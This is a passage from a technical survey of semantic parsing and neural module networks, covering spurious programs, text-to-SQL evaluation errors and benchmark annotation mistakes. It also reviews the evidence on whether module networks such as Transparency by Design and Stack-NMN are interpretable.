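| Goldman and colleagues, full method | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues, starting point | 85.4% | 64.8% |
| Gupta and colleagues, new language | 88.2% | 73.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues, new language and shared-phrase reward | 89.6% | 75.9% |
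| Lee and colleagues, wider search without the filter | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, with the filter | 90.5% | 78.8% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to spurious programs, and the filter adds only one point there. In the hand-labelled sample, nearly everything the filter removed was spurious, but it removed only 40% of the spurious programs. Requiring full agreement with the majority removed 82% of them, but the resulting parser did worse on test sentences. Lee and colleagues suspect that a strict filter discards too many correct programs early in training, when the majority is less reliable.

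The majority can also be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", it favoured "at least 2", which Lee and colleagues count as an error because they read the sentence as "exactly 2". Goldman and colleagues count "exactly 2" as the error in sentences of this kind, so no filter could satisfy both teams.

Another method is to test whether the question can be reconstructed from the program. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, train a second network to do this and use its success as an additional training signal for the parser. From `count(lanes = 4)`, such a network should produce something like "How many bridges have four lanes?", which is a poor match for a question about stone. For "who are coca-cola's endorsers", the original parser gave a higher score to a program about nutrition facts than to one about product endorsements, and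 the additional training lowered the nutrition program's score. The parser's overall score rose only slightly, from 32.4 to 33.1 out of 100 on one collection of questions and from 17.30 to 17.33 on another. Cheng and Lapata give examples of spurious programs that lost probability but don't count how many remained.

### What triggered Neural Programmer's operators

Mudrakarta and colleagues studied which words a trained parser, Neural Programmer, depended on when making its choices. Neural Programmer answers questions about Wikipedia tables with a program of four operations, each applied to a column, and it learns from answers alone. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016) had already noted that some of its programs got the right answer but would fail on other tables.

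The study used a technique called integrated gradients, which measures how much each word contributed to the choice of an operator. It starts from an empty question x′ and moves gradually to the real question x, adding up the effect of each word along the way:

`IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα`

F is the probability of the chosen operator, and i indexes the parts of the input. The contributions add up to the operator's probability for the real question minus its probability for the empty one.

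Many of the words that influenced Neural Programmer's choice of operators were irrelevant. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operator `next`, and removing it changed the program and made the answer wrong. "Not" triggered `next`, `last` and `min`. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the program excluded the last row and then took the first of the remaining rows. The answer was right because the table happened to list nations in order of gold medals. Neural Programmer also produced a default program for each table when given no question, and on average 36.9% of the operators it chose for real questions matched those in the default program.

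Mudrakarta and colleagues then altered the questions and tables without retraining the network:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Common words such as "at" and "the" removed | 28.5% |
| Tables altered by the method of Pasupat and Liang | 23% |
| "in not a lot of words" added before the question | 20.6% |
| "in not a lot of words" added after the question | 10.0% |
| Four phrases made of trigger words, combined | 3.3% |
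| Two phrases without trigger words, combined | 27.1% |

The combined figures appear to use a strict test, in which a question counts as right only if the answer stays right with every phrase in both positions. The phrases without trigger words, "please answer" and "do you know", show that some of the loss comes from adding any text. The altered tables are the most direct evidence of spurious programs, because the questions stay the same. Neural Programmer lost nearly a third of its right answers on those tables.

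### Errors in the evaluation

A wrong program can go undetected on the test set, just as it can on the training set. Much of the work on this problem concerns text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language. The usual test runs the system's query and a gold query on one database and compares the results. On the original bridge table, this test would accept the count of steel bridges as correct.

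Comparing the text of the two queries has the opposite fault, because it rejects correct queries that are written differently. The two queries are equivalent if they would return the same result on every possible database, but no algorithm can decide this for all queries. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximate this test with a set of databases chosen to expose mistakes. They make small changes to each gold query, producing an average of 94 variants that probably mean something different. If the gold query asks for people aged 34 or over, one variant asks for people over 34, and only a database that includes somebody aged exactly 34 can distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues then generate 1,000 random databases and keep one only if it distinguishes the gold query from a variant that the databases already kept do not. This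 leaves an average of 42 databases per query, which together distinguish more than 99% of the variants from the gold query.

Zhong and colleagues applied the test to 21 systems on Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL collection. Testing on a single database had overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 9.0 at most. On the hardest questions, the overstatement averaged 11.0 points and reached 17.6. The systems' overall ranking hardly changed, so a single database was more reliable for comparing systems than for measuring their accuracy. Two queries that give the same results on all 42 databases may still not be equivalent, and Zhong and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise for the metric may eventually produce wrong queries that pass the test.

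*SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to search for a database on which two queries return different results. One of its examples, from the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, is the question of how many male patients with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. The system's query and the gold query both return 2 on the benchmark's database, but *SpotIt* presents them as a mismatch that ordinary testing can miss. A mismatch doesn't show which query is wrong, because the question may be ambiguous or the gold query may contain the mistake.

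Mistakes in gold queries are very common. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a standard subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the examples they could check in the newer Spider 2.0-Snow. The errors include wrong queries, ambiguous questions and false background information. For one question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, the gold query also counted kindergarten pupils.

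They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and had to change the gold query in 41. In six, they had to add data because a wrong query returned the same result as the right one. For example, one question asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, but its gold query sorted the lap times as text. They added a lap of just over 11 minutes, which sorts before a two-minute lap when both are treated as text. In this sample, wrong gold queries were much more common than coincidental matches, although the six include only the matches that the reviewers noticed.

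After the corrections, some of the 16 systems tested moved up or down the ranking by as many as nine places. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, largely because errors in the old gold queries had caused its correct queries to be marked wrong. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two questions where it had wrongly counted duplicates. The annotators had made the same mistake, so the original benchmark had marked both queries right.

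## How is a neural module network assembled and trained?

Fixed code gives a correct answer when it runs a correct program on correct data. A module network runs its program with learned modules, so even a correct program is of little use until those modules are trained. In the earliest module networks, an off-the-shelf grammatical parser supplied the program, and training changed only the modules. Later systems also learned to write the program, and their modules became less specialised.

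### Five types of module

*Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) uses five types of module. Most output attention maps, and the last module in each network produces a label, which is a set of scores over the possible answers.

| Type | Input | Output | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | image | attention map | scores each position by a weighted sum of its image features |
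| `transform` | attention map | attention map | moves attention between positions, using a small two-layer network |
| `combine` | two attention maps | attention map | merges the maps with a learned filter |
| `describe` | image and attention map | label | averages the image features where the map is large, then scores the answers |
| `measure` | attention map | label | scores the answers from the map alone |

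A word in square brackets distinguishes modules of the same type, so `find[red]` and `find[circle]` perform the same computation with different weights. The names in the table come from the conference version of the paper, *Neural Module Networks* (2016). The first version used the names `attend`, `re-attend` and `classify` for `find`, `transform` and `describe`.

A module's type limits what it can compute. For example, `transform[above]` receives an attention map but no image, so it cannot detect red shapes itself. The word in brackets does not limit the module in this way. The paper describes `combine[or]` as active where its first input is active and its second is not, which is the meaning of "but not" rather than "or". The network would have trained in exactly the same way under either name.

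### From a question to a layout

The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one of the paper's examples, becomes a short expression like `is(red, above(circle))` in two steps. The Stanford Parser, a standard tool for grammatical analysis, works out which words depend on which and reduces words to their dictionary forms. Hand-written rules then drop words like "the" and keep only the parts connected to the question word or to "is".

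The position of each word in the expression determines its module. "Red" and "circle" have nothing beneath them, so they become `find` modules. "Above" has one thing beneath it and becomes a `transform`. The word at the top becomes a `measure`, and a `combine` joins the two parts below it:

`measure[is](combine[and](find[red], transform[above](find[circle])))`

Now imagine a picture with four shapes on a three-by-three grid:

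| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | red square | |
| Centre | green triangle | blue circle | |
| Bottom | | | red triangle |

If every module does what its name says, the run goes like this:

| Step | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| `find[red]` | the picture | large at top middle and bottom right |
| `find[circle]` | the picture | large at the centre |
| `transform[above]` | the map from `find[circle]` | large at top middle |
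| `combine[and]` | the maps from `find[red]` and `transform[above]` | large at top middle |
| `measure[is]` | the map from `combine[and]` | yes |

Without the red square, `find[red]` would mark only the bottom right. The two maps would then have no position in common, and `measure[is]` should output "no". The weights in a map don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be close to zero, which lets `measure` detect that something is missing.

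The grammatical parser makes mistakes. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses of questions about photographs by hand and found that the parser got 80–90% of the questions about simple properties right, but often included irrelevant words when parsing harder questions. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)` instead of `be(people, work)`. Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, call parsing a bottleneck because it fixes the structure of the network and no later step can recover from its errors.

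### How a module gets its meaning

Training on answers adjusts all the modules in a network together. Some modules appear in far more questions than others, so Andreas and colleagues used a training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

Nothing in this procedure depends on what a module's name means. Andreas and colleagues call labels such as "cat" and "color" "a notational convenience". If `find[cat]` comes to recognise cats rather than couches, it does so only as a by-product of training. Replacing "cat" with "module 17" in every layout before training would produce the same network.

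The module's name determines which questions share its weights. "What color is the circle?" becomes `describe[color](find[circle])`, which uses the same `find[circle]` as the question about the red shape. Suppose `find[circle]` had learned to mark the position above each circle, and `transform[above]` had learned to leave its map unchanged. The network would still answer the question about the red shape correctly. But `describe[color]` would then use the wrong part of the picture and often name the wrong colour, and training on that question would push `find[circle]` back towards marking the circles themselves. In the slides of a talk on the work, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues write that module specialisation is "driven entirely by context".

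That makes the variety of contexts important, and it differed greatly between the two datasets. SHAPES, which they made themselves, pairs each of 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes with 64 pictures. Its training questions use only 8 modules in 164 different layouts, so most modules appear in many combinations. VQA has more than 200,000 photographs, each with three human-written questions. Its layouts use 877 modules, but never more than four at a time, and none includes `transform`. Accuracy was best when every layout ended in `describe`, even for questions about quantity. Words that occur fewer than ten times in the training data all share one module, so its weights have to serve for many unrelated things.

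On SHAPES, a dataset built to require several steps, the module network answered 90.6% of the test questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer scored 63.0%, and a network without modules, which combined one summary of the question with one of the picture, scored 65.3%. The talk also reports 76.5% for a stronger competitor that uses attention but has a fixed structure. The question-specific layouts clearly helped on this dataset.

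### A second network that never sees the picture

For photographs, which were harder, Andreas and colleagues added a second network that receives only the question. One reason they give is that the parsing rules discard grammar that can affect the answer. For example, "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, though one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". The other reason is that the second network can supply background knowledge. If the photograph is poor, it can sensibly guess that a bear is brown rather than green.

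The first version of the system combined the two networks' answers with a geometric average. For each answer, it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose that for a picture of a polar bear, the modules give "white" 0.6 and "brown" 0.4, while the question-only network gives "white" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. The average gives "brown" 0.71, so the system answers "brown" even though the modules gave "white" the higher probability. The conference version merges the two networks slightly earlier, just before a final learned layer that produces the answer.

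Either arrangement creates a bypass, a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the named steps. The scores on VQA give some idea of how much the system relied on it:

| | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| Modules alone | 42.7% | 54.8% |
| Both together | 54.8% | 58.0% |

In the first version, the modules scored lower with the photograph than the question-only network did without it. In the conference version, the modules did better overall, but not on yes-or-no questions, where they scored 70.7% alone, the question-only network 78.7% and the two together 81.2%. Adding the modules and the photograph gained only 2.5 points over the question alone, so when this system answers "yes" and displays an attention map, the map may have had little to do with the answer. The modules mattered much more for questions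 whose answers are neither yes-or-no nor a number, where they scored 39.2% alone, the question-only network 28.1% and the two together 43.3%.

Another comparison separates the effect of the layouts from the effect of attention in general. Andreas and colleagues trained a network that used the same layout, one `find` followed by one `describe`, and the same weights for every question. They kept the question-only network alongside it. This version scored 57.2%, so tailoring the layout and modules to the question raised the score by 0.8 points on photographs. Wu and colleagues regard the averaging as a workaround for the information the parser discards. They also note that VQA contains few questions complex enough to need a module network.

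### Learning to choose a layout

*Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) describes the next system, the dynamic neural module network, which chooses among candidate layouts for each question instead of taking a single layout from the parser. It works on photographs and on databases, where attention is a set of weights over entries such as cities and states.

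For "What cities are in Georgia?", the grammatical parse gives two fragments. The noun "cities" becomes `find[city]`, and the phrase "in Georgia" becomes `relate[in](lookup[Georgia])`, where `lookup` puts all its attention on the entry for Georgia. The system can use either fragment alone or join both with `and`, then put one of two kinds of module at the top, so there are six candidate layouts.

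`relate` does the job of the older `transform`. The main modules have these formulas:

`find[i] = softmax(a ⊙ σ(B vᵢ ⊕ C W ⊕ d))`

`relate[i](h) = softmax(a ⊙ σ(B vᵢ ⊕ C W ⊕ D w̄(h) ⊕ e))`

`and(h¹, h², …) = h¹ ⊙ h² ⊙ …`

`describe[i](h) = softmax(A σ(B w̄(h) + vᵢ))`

`W` holds one list of features for each image region or database entry, `vᵢ` is a learned vector for the word i, and `h` is an incoming attention map. The other single letters are learned weights, and each type of module has its own. The symbols ⊙ and ⊕ mean element-by-element multiplication and addition. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. `w̄(h)` is the average of the features in `W`, weighted by `h`.

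`find` therefore scores every entry by how well its features fit the word. `relate` does the same but also takes into account the features of whatever `h` currently marks, so that `relate[in]` can give different results for Georgia and Texas. `describe` averages the features under the attention map and uses the average, together with its own word, to score the answers. `and` has no learned weights, unlike the old `combine[and]`, and simply multiplies:

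| Entry | `find[city]` | `relate[in](lookup[Georgia])` | `and` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.150 |
| Savannah | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.150 |
| Austin | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Georgia | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

These invented numbers show what the modules should produce. If the product is wrong, one of the two maps that went into it must be wrong, so the design is easier to check at this step.

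In the first system, the modules `find[state]` and `find[province]` had separate weights and had to learn separately. Here they share most of their weights and differ only in the vector `vᵢ`. If training gives the two words similar vectors, the modules behave alike without anyone having to write a dictionary entry equating the words.

### Training the choice with REINFORCE

A small network scores each candidate layout from the question and a list of the layout's modules, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A semantic parser ranks programs in a similar way, but it has far too many possible programs to list, and running one takes almost no computation. The dynamic network has only a handful of layouts, but running one takes much more computation because an image has to pass through a large neural network.

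Training therefore samples one layout and runs only that. The modules in it learn as before, by small adjustments that make the right answer more probable. The choice of layout can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing halfway between two layouts. For the choice, Andreas and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of the scoring network in the direction

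`∇ log p(z | x) · log p(y | z, w)`

The first factor is the change that would make the sampled layout z more probable for the question x. The second is the log probability that this layout gave to the right answer y on the image or database w. A log probability is never above zero, so the update almost always makes a sampled layout less probable, but only slightly if the layout gave the right answer a high probability.

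Suppose two layouts each have a probability of 0.5, and the good layout gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, while the bad one gives it 0.2. If training adjusts the two layouts' scores directly with a step size of 1, sampling the good layout lowers its score by 0.11 and raises the other's by 0.11. Sampling the bad layout lowers its score by 0.80 and raises the good one's by 0.80. On average, the good layout's score rises by 0.35 per update, though half of the updates lower it.

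The improvement over the fixed parse was small on photographs, from 58.7% to 59.4%. The best layouts for photographs were still simple and used only `find`, `and` and `describe`. On GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about places, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3%. The gain was larger, from 35.7% to 42.9%, on a harder version of GeoQA that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", which need different modules at the top.

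For photographs, the dynamic network kept the bypass. It adds a summary of the question to the last module's output before scoring the answers. Andreas and colleagues write that this "allows the question to influence the answer directly".

### Writing the layout from scratch

The dynamic network still depended on a grammatical parser for its candidates. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, removed the parser. Their End-to-End Module Network writes the layout with a sequence model, a neural network of the kind used for translation, which reads the question and produces module names one at a time. "How many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" should become

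`count(relate(find()))`

The sequence model writes this from the inside out, as `find`, `relate`, `count`. (Hu and colleagues call the middle module `relocate`.)

The brackets after `find` are empty because the layout no longer contains any words. As the sequence model writes each module, it also produces a set of attention weights αᵢ over the words of the question, and the module receives the weighted sum of their vectors wᵢ:

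`x = Σ αᵢ wᵢ`

Here `find` should receive mostly "matte" and "ball", and `relate` should receive mostly "size". A single `find` network now handles every object and property, and training determines which words it receives.

Hu and colleagues tested the system mainly on CLEVR, a collection of 100,000 computer-rendered images of simple objects and more than 850,000 generated questions. One long question requires a system to find a big sphere, then a brown metal object to its left, then a cylinder to the left of that, and give the cylinder's size. A program generated every question, so CLEVR supplies a gold program for each one.

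Learning the sequence model, the word weights and the modules together from answers is difficult, so Hu and colleagues started with imitation. They used hand-written rules to convert the gold programs into layouts for their own modules. They first trained the sequence model to reproduce these expert layouts while the modules learned to answer questions with them. They then discarded the expert layouts and continued with REINFORCE, which could change the layouts if that improved the answers. They also subtracted a running average of recent results from each new result. In the example of the two layouts, subtracting the exact average raises the good layout's score by 0.35 whichever layout is sampled, so no update goes in the wrong direction.

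| System | All CLEVR questions | Comparing sizes | Comparing colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network without modules | 68.5% | 52% | 55% |
| Hu and colleagues, answers only | 69.0% | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| Modules of the first system, on expert layouts | 72.1% | 80.7% | 74.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, imitation | 78.9% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, imitation and then search | 83.7% | 92.6% | 82.8% |

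When trained on answers alone, the module network was hardly better than an attention network without modules. It could usually name the size or colour of a single object, but did no better than guessing on questions that ask whether two objects have the same size or colour. Training on answers alone worked much better on the small SHAPES collection, where the same design reached 96.2% accuracy, compared with 100% with imitation.

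The new modules scored 6.8 points higher than those of the first system on the same expert layouts, and Hu and colleagues credit the attention over words for this. That attention also made the layouts harder to read. `find[red]` shows what the module should find, but for `find()` a reader has to check a second attention map, over the words, which can mix words from different steps. In one of their examples, a `find` that should locate a metallic red thing also gives weight to the word "right". They suggest that the module can use "right" to concentrate on the left half of the image, because a later step will look to the right of whatever it finds. If so, `find` is doing part of the next module's work, which the layout doesn't show.

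The search after imitation had a similar effect on the layouts. For one question comparing the materials of two objects, it inserted an extra `filter` before the comparison. According to Hu and colleagues, this step removes attention that had spread onto empty areas of the image, and it corrected a wrong answer. The expert layout already expressed the question without this step. REINFORCE added it to compensate for an imprecise module, which is a good reason, but a reader wouldn't guess it by comparing the layout with the question.

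### The same network for every function

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) has the most generic modules. Its system consists of a program generator, a sequence model like the one above, and an execution engine made of modules. In earlier systems, people designed a different small network for each operation, such as finding, relating or counting. Here, all functions that take one input have the same architecture and differ only in their learned weights.

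This architecture is a residual block, a standard component of image-recognition networks. It applies two learned filters to its input x and adds the result back to the input:

`output = σ(x + filter₂(σ(filter₁(x))))`

Functions with two inputs, such as `intersect` or `greater_than`, first merge the inputs into one and then do the same. Because every module has an input and output of the same size, any valid program produces a working network, and adding a function requires no new design. A separate classifier turns the last module's output into an answer.

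The modules exchange feature maps instead of attention maps. A feature map has 128 numbers for each position on a 14-by-14 grid, 25,088 in all, while an attention map on the same grid would have 196. An attention map can encode little more than where to look, but a feature map can also encode the colour, shape and material of everything in the picture, whatever the module's name. Information beyond what the name describes is called leakage. A residual block makes leakage easy because it adds its input to its output, so with all its weights at zero it passes on its input unchanged. A module for blue therefore has to learn to erase the objects that are not blue.

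Johnson and colleagues closed the question-only bypass by never giving their modules the words of the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the program. The functions are also word-specific again, with different modules for purple and blue, for example. This makes the programs easier to read than those of Hu and colleagues, although what passes between the modules is much harder to interpret.

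Training requires some gold programs. According to Johnson and colleagues, learning everything jointly from answers is hard because the generator has to produce the right program before its functions have meanings, while the modules have to produce right answers from programs that may not express the question. A semantic parser has only the first difficulty, in a milder form, because its functions have fixed meanings from the start. Johnson and colleagues therefore train in three stages. They first train the generator on a limited set of questions with gold programs. They then keep the generator fixed and train the modules on all the questions and answers, using the generator's programs. Finally, they use REINFORCE to train both together, with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right.

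| System | Gold programs | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best network without modules | none | 73.2% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| People, on a sample of 5,500 questions | – | 92.6% |

When all 700,000 training questions have gold programs, the generator and the modules can learn separately. Using 18,000 gold programs instead lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so the generator cannot have memorised most of them from so few examples. With about 20,000 gold programs, nearly all the programs it wrote matched the gold program exactly. The generator learns which steps to write from the gold programs, but the modules learn from answers alone, even in the system with 700,000 programs. No training data specifies what each step should output.

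The best system from Hu and colleagues scored 83.7%, 13.2 points below Johnson and colleagues' system. Counting questions showed one of the largest differences, with accuracy rising from 68.5% to 92.7%. Passing feature maps between modules instead of attention maps probably helped, since a module that counts can use more than a map of where to look. But Johnson and colleagues also took their image features from a stronger recognition network, and they kept more of the detail of the gold programs, which Hu and colleagues had simplified so that every intermediate result would be an attention map. Neither experiment measures how much of the gain came from feature maps alone.

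It is easier to establish that a reader can't check a step of the program by looking at its output, though they can still compare the program with the question. For the question "Are there more cubes than spheres?", a program in this system would apply `greater_than` to two counts. In a semantic parser, those counts would be two numbers, say 3 and 2, which anyone could check against the picture. Here each `count` returns 25,088 numbers, none of which has to be the count. To get an idea of what their modules had learned, Johnson and colleagues had to compute separate images showing which positions in the last feature map most affected the answer scores.

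## What evidence was given that module networks were interpretable?

Early papers on module networks mostly supported their claims of interpretability with pictures of this kind. As Subramanian and colleagues later pointed out, most of these papers examined intermediate outputs for a few examples and did not measure how often those outputs were right. The evidence improved from 2018, when researchers began to score attention maps and test what people learned from them.

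### One question about shapes

Andreas and colleagues showed the attention maps for one SHAPES question, "Is there a red shape above a circle?", and each map matched the name of the module that produced it. They concluded that joint training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules".

The maps were real outputs of the trained network, and they rule out some failures on this picture. For example, a reader would have seen it if `find[circle]` had marked the position above each circle and `transform[above]` had left the map unchanged. But one example shows only that the modules can perform the steps they are named for, not how often they do. SHAPES has 15,616 pairs of questions and pictures, so even if all the maps were right for only one pair in ten, there would be more than 1,500 good examples to print.

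### Swapping one module

Johnson and colleagues went further by changing the program. Their modules exchange feature maps, which people can't read directly, so they computed a picture from the last feature map F:

`picture(p) = ‖∂S/∂F(p)‖`

F(p) is the list of 128 numbers at position p, and S is the sum of the scores for all possible answers. The picture is bright wherever a small change in those numbers would change S a lot. When Johnson and colleagues replaced the "purple" module with the "blue" one, "left" with "right", or "and" with "or", both the answer and the picture changed drastically. They took this to show that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

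This test is better evidence than a picture alone because it rules out a network that ignores its program, in which replacing a module would not change the answer. But it doesn't establish which module does the filtering. Consider a program that filters for purple and then counts, run on a scene with two purple objects and three blue ones. A proper `filter[purple]` removes the blue objects and leaves `count` with two. `filter[purple]` could instead remove nothing and only add a mark to the feature map, and `count` could have learned to count only purple objects when that mark is present. Replacing purple with blue changes the answer from 2 to 3 in both networks, and the bright areas could move from the purple objects to the blue ones in both. The feature map has 128 numbers at each position, which is ample room for such a mark.

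Ruling out the second network would require looking at what `filter[purple]` passes on. To show the steps of a program, Johnson and colleagues asked a series of questions, each with a program one module longer than the last, and computed the picture for the end of each program. Each picture therefore comes from a different program, and none shows what a module does in the middle of a longer one.

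### Why gradients are a poor view of the middle

An alternative is to compute the same kind of picture for an intermediate feature map. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, tried this on a module network and found the results unreliable. In their example, one module should mark a brown cylinder, and the next reads off the cylinder's colour. When they replaced the second module with one that reads off size, the picture for the first module changed, although that module's input and weights stayed the same.

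This follows from the way gradients work. If F₁ is the output of the first module and F₂ is the output of the second, then

`∂S/∂F₁ = ∂S/∂F₂ × ∂F₂/∂F₁`

Replacing the second module changes both factors on the right, but leaves F₁ itself unchanged.

The extreme case is a linear function, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses as an illustration. Suppose the first module outputs one number for each of two positions, x₁ and x₂, and the rest of the network computes 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂. The gradient is 0.8 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. The picture would be brightest at the first position even if the module had put all its attention on the second. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that a picture is useful for debugging only if it depends on the model's weights, and proposes randomising the weights to check. Randomising the first module's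 weights would leave its picture unchanged. Real networks aren't linear, so their gradients depend partly on the module's output, but they also depend on everything that comes after the module.

The objection does not apply directly to the pictures Johnson and colleagues published. They computed theirs near the end of the network, where Mascharka and colleagues accept that gradients can give reasonable pictures.

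Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVR-Ref+*, found a way to view a module network's intermediate results without using gradients. They adapted the system of Johnson and colleagues to outline the objects described by phrases such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". A final module learns to turn the last feature map into an outline. After training, Liu and colleagues attached this module to the intermediate feature maps and obtained clear outlines of the objects at each step. The network also correctly outlined nothing when a phrase described no object in the scene, although every training phrase had described at least one. They call their results "direct and quantitative proof" that modules behave as intended.

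These outlines don't depend on the later modules of the program, so they avoid the objection to gradients. But an outline of the brown sphere shows only that the feature map contains enough information to locate the sphere. The same map might also contain the cylinders, which the module should have removed. The result is also easier to get in this task than in question answering. "The brown sphere" is a complete phrase, so the module that finds the sphere can come last in a program, where training corrects its outline directly. Modules trained only to produce words never get that correction. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier pictures were poor because researchers had trained networks to answer in words and then examined where they attended in an image.

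### A module that reads ahead

The 2017 network of Hu and colleagues passes attention maps between its modules, so a reader can inspect each step without computing gradients or doing extra training. Inspection showed that the `find` module for a metallic red thing also gives weight to the word "right", perhaps to favour the left half of the image. An object at the right-hand edge can't have much to the right of it, so favouring the left would often help the network answer correctly. Hu and colleagues included this module among their examples of modules with "intuitive semantics".

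This still doesn't match the module's name, because whether something is red and metallic doesn't depend on where it is or what the program will do next. Suppose the only red metallic object is a ball in the right half of the image, with a small cube further to the right. A `find` that favours the left half may miss the ball, and the next module will then start from the wrong place. Someone who inspects the maps would conclude that `find` has trouble recognising red metal, and might train it on more red metal objects, which wouldn't address the cause.

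The published example shows only that `find` received the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that the module used the word to favour the left half of the image, but testing this would require moving the object across the image. They named each module after its "potential functionality" and acknowledged that they did not restrict its behaviour during training.

### Masks that the modules have to use

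Mascharka and colleagues did restrict it. Their Transparency by Design network uses the programs of Johnson and colleagues but replaces most of the feature maps with masks. A mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each position. The numbers are independent, so a module that detects cars can give full weight to two cars at once, whereas a softmax would have to split the weight between them.

An `Attention` module, the equivalent of `find` or `filter`, works in three steps:

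1. It multiplies the image features at each position by the incoming mask.
2. It applies two learned filters to the result.
3. It reduces the 128 numbers at each position to one, which becomes the new mask.

Because of the multiplication, a module can't ignore the mask it receives. If the mask is close to zero over an object, the module gets almost no information about that object. Hidden marks like those in the purple example are also much harder to pass on when a mask has only one number per position. `And` takes the smaller of two mask values at each position and `Or` takes the larger, so neither needs training.

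The first version answered 98.7% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, compared with 96.9% for Johnson and colleagues' model. But its masks had faint attention scattered over the background. Mascharka and colleagues explain that the later `Query` modules, which read off properties such as colour, had learned to ignore empty areas. Stray attention there caused no wrong answers, so training on answers did not correct the `Attention` modules that produced it.

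They therefore added a penalty to the training objective, equal to the sum of all the mask values multiplied by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For a 14-by-14 mask with a stray value of 0.1 everywhere, the penalty is only about 0.000005. That is enough to remove the stray values, because lowering them doesn't make the answers worse. Lowering the mask over an object that matters would cause wrong answers, which would increase the training loss by far more than the penalty fell. They also doubled the resolution of the image features in each direction, to 28 by 28, because the modules had trouble separating objects that were close together.

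To measure the effect, they generated 1,000 new images with 10,000 questions. For each region that an `Attention` module marked, they checked whether its centre of mass fell on an object the module should have marked. Precision is the share of marked regions that pass this check, and recall is the share of the correct objects that the module marked.

| Version | CLEVR accuracy | Precision | Recall |
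|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With the penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With the penalty and higher resolution | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The penalty more than doubled precision while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. A network can therefore answer almost every question correctly even when more than half of the regions its modules mark are wrong. Most of those errors were in the background, and precision was already 0.95 when Mascharka and colleagues counted only attention on objects. Still, nobody could have worked out either precision figure from the network's answers.

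These are the best measurements in this group of papers, but they cover only the `Attention` modules. For `Relate`, which moves attention to the left or right of an object, and `Same`, which finds objects with a matching property, the paper shows example masks instead of measurements. `Query` and `Compare` output feature maps that people can't read. Mascharka and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, since "what shape" doesn't correspond to any region of an image. However, `Query` modules also count, so a reader can check which objects the network marked but can't see the count.

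The scores also come from images like those in the training data. Mascharka and colleagues trained another copy of the network on scenes in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. They then tested it on scenes with the two sets of colours swapped. `Attention[cube]` missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. The network's chance of identifying an object correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.22 for shape, but only from 0.91 to 0.84 for colour. `Attention[cube]` had learned something closer to "cube in one of the usual colours", which gives the same masks as "cube" on the training scenes. `Attention[brown]` did match its name, at least in the printed example, where it correctly marked a brown cylinder although the training scenes contained none.

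### Asking people

An accurate mask may still be of no use to the person looking at it. In their 2018 paper on the Stack Neural Module Network (Stack-NMN), Hu and colleagues noted that earlier papers had often suggested module networks were easier for people to understand, but had not tested this on people. Hu and colleagues ran two studies to test this claim.

Stack-NMN doesn't choose a single module at each step. A controller reads the question and gives each of nine modules a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The network runs all nine modules and averages their results:

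`A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σ wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ Aₘ⁽ᵗ⁾`

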